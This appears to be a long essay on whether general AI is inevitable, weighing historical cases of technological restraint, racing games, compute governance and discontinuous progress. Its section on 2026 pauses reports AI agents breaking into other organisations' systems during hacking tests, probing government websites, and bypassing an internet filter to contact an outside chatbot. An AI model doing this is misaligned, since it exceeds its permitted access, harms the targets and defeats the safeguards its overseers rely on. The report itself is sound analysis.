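Barnett and colleagues also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies. But the Aztecs made no practical use of the wheel and had no iron tools, although people in the Old World had been smelting iron for more than 2,500 years. *No True Scotland*, an online essay that collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies, also concludes that technology can develop along more viable paths than we would naively assume.

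If societies converge only this slowly, a technology can be "inevitable" and still arrive thousands of years later in one place than in another. Delays would probably be much shorter today, because countries trade, spy on each other and read the same journals, though the Aztec case isn't evidence for that.

Some critics of the Mechanize essay object that history often depends on a few people and moments. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm and didn't report an attack. If he had, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The critics add that small differences accumulate, so the histories of technology in different possible worlds should become less alike over time.

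Petrov's decision shows that one person might have ended AI research along with much of civilization. People who refuse to build general AI hope to stop it while the rest of science carries on, and his case doesn't show that one person could do that. Small differences can have large, lasting effects, but competition makes this less likely in invention, since someone else usually replaces an inventor who drops out.

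Individual decisions may still determine who builds general AI first, when and how carefully. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay it. If the leading company quits while a year ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival carries on at the same speed, general AI comes no more than a year later. The delay could be longer if the rival had been learning from the leader's published work, or shorter if the leader's staff went to work for the rival. Even a year could matter a great deal to people trying to make the system safe.

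### Who gains from the claim

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, argues that talk of general AI gives their plans a "veneer of inevitability". The belief that if one company doesn't build it, another will, gives governments an excuse not to intervene and investors a reason to keep paying for data centres. The institute thinks warnings of catastrophe have much the same effect as boasts, since both make AI look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

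The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, also advises readers to notice who is making the claim, because AI companies make money when AI is adopted. He finds the national security argument the most persuasive, but worries that people who accept it completely will overlook the chance to agree on limits with their adversaries. He points out that Americans once saw smartphones as an unavoidable part of childhood, and then school districts began to ban them. That is a fair warning against assuming that habits can't change, although these bans limit the use of a technology that already exists.

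Mechanize has an interest in calling full automation inevitable, since its founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to help speed it up. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that promotes philosophy among people who build technology, replies that they use inevitability to escape blame for hastening harmful technologies. Even if the founders are right about the future, that doesn't seem to excuse hastening harm, just as a careless doctor is still to blame for a patient's early death even though every patient eventually dies.

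None of this shows that the claim is false. A speaker's interest matters more when we have to take their word for something. If the head of an AI company says that unpublished results put general AI two years away, outsiders can't check, so the speaker's interest is a good reason for doubt. But anyone can look up when Hall and Héroult made their discoveries and judge what follows. People with the opposite interest also make the claim. Vinge, for example, feared such a machine and gained nothing obvious from saying that nobody could prevent it.

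The AI Now Institute also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent a billion dollars on AI, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed by its own standards, which shows that competition can prompt an attempt without guaranteeing its success. The comparison with today has grown weaker, because larger computers and more data have since greatly improved what AI can do.

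### Why the dispute is partly about history

Much of this disagreement has little to do with how AI works. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far back in history we should look when making predictions, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. They think science can't prove any of the answers, and that knowing a lot about neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on these questions.

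Fisher and Severini give the example of a long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used. Modis thinks that Kurzweil's exponential curve is the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves look alike until the levelling begins, so it is hard to tell from past data which one is right. Kurzweil has said that they differ only over how long the levelling will take. Modis's method also has trouble predicting the levelling. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but by the time Fisher and Severini wrote, it had reached about 92% in the United States and was still rising.

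Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures. In the first, obstacles to progress multiply faster than people can overcome them, so technology stagnates. In the second, people overcome obstacles as fast as they arise. In the third, each innovation makes the next one easier, so progress accelerates. They cite economists who estimated in 2020 that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. This estimate supports the first future but doesn't prove it, and it comes from a time when people did nearly all the research.

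The claim that someone else will always build general AI also generalizes from how past competitors behaved, so a computer scientist is in no better position to judge it than a historian or a diplomat.

### A race between two builders

A simple game makes the reasoning about rivals more precise. Two groups each decide whether to build general AI or refrain, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one group's payoffs in two versions of the game, and the other group's payoffs are the same. Higher numbers are better.

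| Your choice | Race for a prize: rival refrains | Race for a prize: rival builds | Dangerous race: rival refrains | Dangerous race: rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the race for a prize, building is always better. You get 4 instead of 3 if your rival refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if your rival builds. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both build and get 2 each, although you would have got 3 each if you had both refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think general AI is unavoidable usually have something like it in mind.

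In the dangerous race, a group that builds alone gets only 2, perhaps because it might lose control of what it builds. Mutual restraint is stable, since a group that switched to building would go from 3 to 2. But mutual building is also stable, since a group that stopped alone would go from 1 to 0. Each group's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. A group that thinks its rival will refrain with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from refraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from building, so refraining is better when *p* is more than one half.

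Two groups that both understand the danger of advanced AI might still race to build it because neither trusts the other. Inspections could help by letting each see that the other has stopped. If only one group sees the danger and its rival believes they are racing for a prize, the rival will build, and the first group then does better to build as well.

A government can also change the game by penalizing groups that build. In the race for a prize, any penalty greater than 1 makes refraining the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the groups face the same choice every year and care enough about later years, each may also refrain for fear that the other will retaliate. But that threat doesn't work if the first group to build general AI wins permanently.

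Beliefs about inevitability affect these choices. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". In the dangerous race, two groups that are each sure the other will build should both build, and their beliefs then come true. Fisher and Severini write that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

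### How many groups have to refuse

Restraint gets harder with more than two groups, because it fails if any one of them builds general AI. Suppose each group able to build it has a 99% chance of refraining, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refrain is about 95% with five groups (0.99⁵), but about one in 23,000 with a thousand (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The chance also falls over time. If each group has a fresh 1% chance of building it every year, the chance that five groups all refrain for twenty years is about 37%.

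These figures assume that the groups decide independently, but in reality they share laws, investors and public opinion. This hardly matters with five groups, because if each has a 1% chance of building general AI, the chance that at least one does is at most 5%, however their decisions are connected. It matters much more with a thousand groups. Suppose a treaty has a 90% chance of working. If it works, each group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of building general AI, and if it fails, each has a 10% chance. Any one group still refrains with a probability of about 0.99, as before, but the probability that all thousand refrain is now about 0.89, because nearly all the risk comes from the treaty failing.

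A law or shared norm can make each group less likely to build. It can also make universal restraint far more likely than multiplying the groups' individual chances of restraint would suggest. Shared influences can also do harm, since a widespread belief that the race had already begun would make every group more likely to build at the same time.

This problem can arise even if no group is greedy or reckless. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". It can occur when several people are each able to take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. They estimate the action's value separately and make honest mistakes. If each acts on their own estimate, the action will be taken whenever the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile, even if all the others disagree.

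Suppose that building general AI now would do harm, with a value of −1, and that each group's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A group will build if its estimate is above zero, which happens about 16% of the time. With five groups whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one builds is about 58%. With twenty equally careful groups, it is about 97%.

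Bostrom and his co-authors suggested that in such cases people should give some weight to what the others think and be slower to act alone. A group about to build general AI could ask why other capable groups have decided against it. If they looked at much the same evidence and meant equally well, their restraint is a sign that its own estimate of the project's value is too high. The sign is weaker if they held back only because they lacked money or were all copying the same cautious group. The curse also works in reverse. If each group could veto a project that would benefit everyone, the most pessimistic group could block it.

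## Has a valuable technology ever been held back, and can AI be?

People have held back several valuable technologies, some for decades. These cases are a better guide to restraint than a hypothetical game between two rivals, because they involved real governments, scientists and money. But none closely resembles AI.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that wouldn't fall directly on them. This excludes technologies that people dropped because they didn't work or didn't pay. By October 2023, AI Impacts had investigated three cases, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of the cost of each.

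| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
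| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards had more to fear from harming volunteers than from delay |

Nobody has shown that geoengineering would work on a large scale, so the first estimate is a guess about a benefit that might not exist. The collection also has the opposite fault to the lists of multiple discoveries, because it includes only technologies that people held back. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often attempts at restraint fail.

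In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that restraint is common and that economic forces are weaker than people think. For example, US regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. Penicillin was neglected, though, whereas AI is attracting investment.

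Grace also thinks restraint doesn't need a world treaty, because countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar limits without negotiating them. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a related case in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Both use human cloning as an example.

### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many people concluded that a cloned baby would soon follow. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf collects predictions that the technology magazine WIRED published over the next five years. The physicist Richard Seed wrote there that cloning was inevitable and that if he didn't do it, someone else would. A cover story in February 2001 promised a human clone within twelve months, and a biotechnology executive said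 someone had probably already made one.

Nobody has ever produced evidence of a cloned person. A company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never offered proof.

The law can explain only part of this. Fewer than 30 of 191 states had outlawed reproductive cloning, according to a UNESCO count cited in the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. Congress passed none of the cloning bills proposed after Dolly, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Diplomats tried to write a binding treaty and failed, as UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* records. They agreed that nobody should clone babies but disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, according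 to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). Many countries still had no ban on reproductive cloning when Greely (2020), in *A real mystery*, asked why nobody had tried it.

Karpf's explanation is that a lone genius can't do this sort of science. Dolly took 277 attempts. A team trying to clone a person would need a laboratory, money and years of work, and at a university its members would have to deceive an ethics board. If caught, they would lose their jobs and probably their careers. President Clinton had also stopped federal funding for the research, and private investors rarely pay for science this uncertain.

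Cloning a person may also be too difficult. Scientists first cloned monkeys by the Dolly method in 2018, 21 years after the news of Dolly. The Science Media Centre puts the efficiency of that work at about 1.5%. Darnovsky (2018), in *First monkeys, and then us?*, thinks the earlier failures with monkeys were one reason the controversy faded. Greely and Lovely say human cloning is technically possible, and scientists made cloned human embryos in 2013. But producing a healthy child is much harder than making an embryo, and Le Page (2024), in *Does the birth of a cloned monkey mean we could now clone*, reports that cloning an adult human may not be possible.

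The two explanations are hard to separate, because cloning might have become easier if laboratories had been free to practise. Either way, nobody gave up much money, because few people want a clone. AI companies, by contrast, already earn billions from systems they hope to develop into general AI. Cloning would also be easier to hide than a large AI project, and many more groups could attempt it. Both should have made restraint harder, so low profit and technical difficulty were probably much of what held cloning back.

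The restraint may not last. In 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the founder of R3 Bio, a Californian start-up, had discussed "body replacement cloning" in a letter to stakeholders. The company calls any allegation that it intends to create human clones "categorically false", according to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*.

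### Heritable gene editing

An edit to an early embryo's DNA can pass to all of the resulting person's descendants. The CRISPR technique made such edits cheap in the early 2010s. At a summit in December 2015, scientists from several countries said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already safely keep such fathers from infecting their children, so the girls had little to gain. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

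Several scientists abroad knew something about He Jiankui's plans, and none of them alerted the public. The world found out soon after the births largely because he wanted recognition. Someone content to stay anonymous might have kept the secret much longer.

The rule held after He broke it. Other scientists condemned him, and nobody has publicly claimed another such birth. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited the practice and that none expressly permitted it. Parents give up little by obeying, since they can usually avoid a serious inherited disease by having a clinic test their embryos. A country that wanted cleverer citizens would have to wait decades for results. But in 2025 the American start-up Preventive said it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

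A small laboratory can edit an embryo, so secret breaches are easier in gene editing than in AI, where only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. But a breach in gene editing does limited damage. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, and governments could then tighten the rules. If the first general AI gave its owner a permanent advantage, or escaped human control, a single breach might make the rules on AI useless.

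### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His government already had nuclear weapons, doubted that germs would be very useful in battle, and didn't want to show poorer countries the way to a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspectors.

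The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. It employed tens of thousands of people on the programme and hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

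The convention still seems to have done some good. No government today admits to having biological weapons, and scientists working on them would have to do so in secret. But the Soviet Union broke the ban for nearly twenty years, even though thousands of its citizens knew. Diplomats later drafted an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories.

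An AI treaty could fail in the same way. From outside, a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. The incentive to cheat would also be stronger, because general AI would be far more profitable than anthrax. But fewer groups could probably break an AI treaty, because the largest models need enormous data centres, while a few technicians can grow bacteria in a modest building.

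### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine have them. Lovely notes that governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear programmes they began. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

Several things held the others back. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to build the bomb and to let inspectors into their nuclear plants. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and South Korea, so they had less need for bombs of their own, and it threatened to withdraw help from some that tried. A bomb also requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make and which inspectors can measure. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in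 2006.

The founders of Mechanize use nuclear weapons as their main example of a technology too useful to give up. That is only partly true, since dozens of countries that could have built the bomb do without it, though most of them had weaker rivals or a nuclear-armed protector. The leading powers built the bomb and kept it. They have cut the number of warheads to less than a fifth of the 1986 peak, as Lovely says, but the United States and Russia still have thousands each. The nuclear record is good evidence that less powerful countries can hold back, but it gives little reason to expect the same of the leaders, and a halt to AI would have to begin with them.

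Lovely also quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks it is unclear when, or even whether, anyone would have built the atomic bomb if the United States hadn't done so during the Second World War. American leaders had wrongly believed they were behind Germany. The war probably brought the bomb forward, but it seems unlikely that nobody would ever have built one, because British scientists had concluded by 1941 that it was feasible, and the Soviet Union had started its own project before Hiroshima.

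General AI would be useful to many more people than nuclear weapons are. Companies can't sell nuclear weapons to the public, so governments that restricted them faced little commercial opposition. Few groups can build the most advanced systems of either kind, and both require large industrial sites, but inspectors can identify enriched uranium much more easily than a forbidden computation.

### Losing the knowledge

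In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, against the common view, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. They had interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and concluded that much of the designers' knowledge was tacit, meaning that they had learned it through practice and couldn't fully write it down. Designers needed years of work beside experienced colleagues to judge whether a new design would behave as the computer predicted. If the laboratories stopped designing and testing, everyone with that judgment would eventually retire and die, and a later generation would have to develop it again.

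MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that countries took longer than expected to build their first bombs, even when they had a good deal of written information. A later episode supports their point. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret warhead material, around 1990. When it needed more, engineers followed the surviving records but couldn't make it work. They spent years and tens of millions of dollars before they discovered that Fogbank had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients that nobody had known was important.

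But the engineers did eventually succeed. People who know that something is possible have a great advantage over its first inventors, and usually have better tools. In an experiment that began in 1964, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that experts considered workable, though they never had to build it. Losing tacit knowledge would therefore delay a new bomb, perhaps by years, without ruling it out.

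The argument is weaker for AI, because people can run a trained model without knowing how its developers made it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and thousands of people already have copies. People can also use such a model to learn a good deal about how to train another one. Knowledge of how to keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips is harder to pass on, and the skill of making the chips is probably harder still. If the chip factories closed for a generation, engineers might need many years to relearn how to make advanced chips. Hardly anyone proposes closing the factories, because the world needs these chips for much more than AI.

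### Is delay worth anything?

The usual reply to these examples is that restraint only delays a technology. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that five other developers could build an AI able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer could. He argues that even if all the strongest developers held back, computers and algorithms would keep improving until weaker ones could build such an AI. He thinks only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both would remove the time limit.

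Lovely concedes that if humanity survives for many thousands of years, nobody can know that it won't eventually build general AI. But he points out that people who call it inevitable usually mean that it is coming soon and that resistance is useless. He thinks it matters a great deal whether it comes in five, 20 or 100 years. Grace thinks that even a year's delay would be valuable, and not only to safety researchers, because public opinion and relations between governments can change quickly. She complains that people treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

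Delay and prevention differ largely in degree. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It will last 20 years on average, with an 8% chance of surviving for 50 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving for a century. If better inspections cut the yearly risk to 1%, the average rises to 100 years, and the chance of surviving a century rises to about 37%. Almost any ban would have some chance of failing, so a long delay is the most its supporters can reasonably promise.

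Yudkowsky's reply is strongest against a short pause by a few companies. If chips keep improving during the pause, developers may make up much of the lost time afterward, and a sudden catch-up could be more dangerous than steady progress. If only the careful companies pause, a careless one could also take the lead.

### Chips as a point of control

Today's most capable models require enormous amounts of compute, so a limit on training is much easier to check than a limit on ideas. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the best AI chips. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. A government can count the chips as they leave the factory and require sellers to report who buys them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and their buildings and cooling equipment show up in satellite photographs.

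Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the weights it was training. Chip owners would declare their training runs, and inspectors would check whether the records on a sample of chips matched. Aguirre suggests building limits into the chips, like the feature that lets a phone maker lock a stolen phone. He also suggests making developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems.

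Lovely adds that a rule could apply only to those who can spend more than $100 million on a single training run, so it would not affect students and small companies. He is answering an entrepreneur who said nobody could regulate AI without controlling every line of code.

Such a system has several weaknesses. Companies already own millions of chips that nobody tracked from the factory, and smugglers move others. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere. China is also building its own chip industry, so the market may not stay so concentrated. Methods that needed little compute would weaken every limit of this type. Even so, a huge training run today is much easier for an inspector to find than anthrax was in the Soviet Union.

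### Letters and promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers wouldn't agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

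The institute's short *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, went further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. The statement set no end date for the ban, so it could last for decades.

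Anthropic had also promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This made the argument that others will build it anyway part of the company's policy.

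### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, companies did stop some of their work after their own systems caused trouble. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days after restarting, it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

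Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted hacking tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after that post.

OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training of its top models. An agent in training had got around a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the decision remained its own. Reuters reported on 28 September,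 citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably keep to what it was allowed to do.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice in a few months, and shelving a flagship model was probably a significant loss. But each company paused independently, for its own reasons, and outsiders had little way to check what had stopped. The pauses known to have ended lasted only weeks. A company can accept a pause that short if its rivals don't get far ahead, so these cases are weak evidence about whether one could stop for five years.

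### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but not to a slower pace, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Industry employees made their own appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons.

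Amodei's position is consistent if he thinks slowing down works only when everyone does it. That position also means his company can keep its current speed until the others agree to slow down.

The American government could impose a limit on all these companies, but President Trump has refused. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

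The United States and China have begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in August 1963, two months after setting up their hotline, but they had been negotiating about tests since 1958. An incident channel could help the US and Chinese governments avoid misunderstanding an accident. To stop the race, they would also have to agree on a limit to training, a way to check it and a penalty for breaking it. As of early October 2026, no binding agreement required either country's companies to halt for long.

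## Do technologies leap ahead, or improve in small steps?

If research continues, how much warning people get will depend partly on how AI improves. A long series of slightly better systems would give them time to see where AI was heading, but a single system far ahead of all earlier ones might not.

### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how often technologies have leapt ahead of their earlier progress. The researchers gathered about ninety suggested cases, partly by offering a bounty, and looked for measures with a usable historical record, such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing.

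The researchers expressed each jump in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, until a new machine took it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken a hundred years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. For trends that were speeding up, they usually assumed exponential growth instead of a straight line. They called a jump of at least a hundred years "large", and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure, because almost any new point can look like a jump when the record is patchy.

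*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Twelve had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

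Some of these jumps had little to do with better technology. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea, and it lost money for years. The record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, by contrast, jumped in 1919 after years of small improvements to aeroplanes. They had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed couldn't affect the record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

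The researchers chose trends where they expected to find jumps, so 12 in 38 is probably well above the figure for technology in general. On average, these trends had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, although long early periods with little data lower that rate. Grace still concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. She also noticed that 15 of the trends had sharply changed speed, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. She hadn't checked this carefully, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

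### Nuclear explosives and chess programs

Engineers rate explosives by their strength per kilogram, with TNT set at 1. Gunpowder scores about 0.5, and the best chemical explosive before 1945 scored just under 2, so strength had doubled not quite twice in about a thousand years. The Nagasaki bomb scored about 4,500, which is more than eleven further doublings. At the old pace, these would have taken about 6,000 years. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000.

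The first nuclear weapons do not appear to have caused a sudden drop in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, an additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including a share of development costs, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

Whether the atomic bomb was a jump therefore depends on what we measure. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts discusses the bomb in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), and a reader objected there that some smooth measure exists for every invention, so finding one proves nothing. The objection is fair, because the cost per ton is a poor guide to what the bomb meant for an enemy. In March 1945 American commanders needed about 280 bombers to burn much of Tokyo, and in August they needed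 one to destroy Hiroshima.

Chess programs, by contrast, improved steadily. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018. Grace found the trend so smooth that a point four years ahead of it stands out. Many people took it for a sudden breakthrough when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 after losing to him in 1996, but programs had already overtaken club players and then masters. Steady progress can look sudden when it passes a level that people care about, such as matching a person.

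### Experts who missed what was near

People who expect general AI to come as a surprise often cite scientists who thought an invention was far off shortly before it arrived. The best-known stories are largely true, but their details affect how well they support this view.

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in December 1903. He was recalling a conversation from seven years earlier, and a biography that Orville approved gives the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur made the forecast at a low point, when their latest glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes and learned what had gone wrong, so the forecast was out of date within months.

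In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed as "moonshine" the hope of getting useful energy by turning one kind of atom into another. He was discussing the methods of the time, and he was right about those, because they used far more energy than they released. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford was less dismissive in private, and had told a senior British official that the subject might one day matter for defence. *The Times* reported the speech the next day. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that the report annoyed him, and that while walking in London he thought of a way to get power from atoms. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more. Nobody knew which element would work until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938.

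The third story is about Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. People often say that three years earlier he was 90% sure a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The story comes from Szilard's memoirs, which say that early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% wasn't remote if they might die of it. Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms says Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years away, but Yudkowsky has lost the source, so that claim is best set aside. Fermi's 10% estimate wasn't clearly a mistake, since things with a 10% chance do happen, and he began doing experiments to find out.

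These stories show that even the people closest to an invention can misjudge its timing. We can't use them to judge how often that happens, because people retell the cases where the experts were wrong. In AI, it is easy to find the opposite mistake of expecting a technology too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

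### A surprise is not a jump

An invention can surprise experts without being much better than what came before. The Wrights' longest flight on their first day lasted 59 seconds. AI Impacts found that between 1903 and 1976 the airspeed record made only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, in 1956. Korzekwa thinks this is the normal pattern, because the first version of a new device is almost always terrible.

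A jump can also be unsurprising to people who follow the technology. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, could carry a weapon from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, when the fastest aircraft needed about 14 hours. Grace points out that someone who had followed rockets could have predicted this. A missile that coasts most of the way has to fly extremely fast to get that far, and rockets were improving faster than planes.

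Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram in 1945, but the physicists on the project had spent years preparing for it. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly came to think such weapons plausible from about 1939, when the best bombs were still chemical. The public was astonished in August 1945 because governments had kept the work secret.

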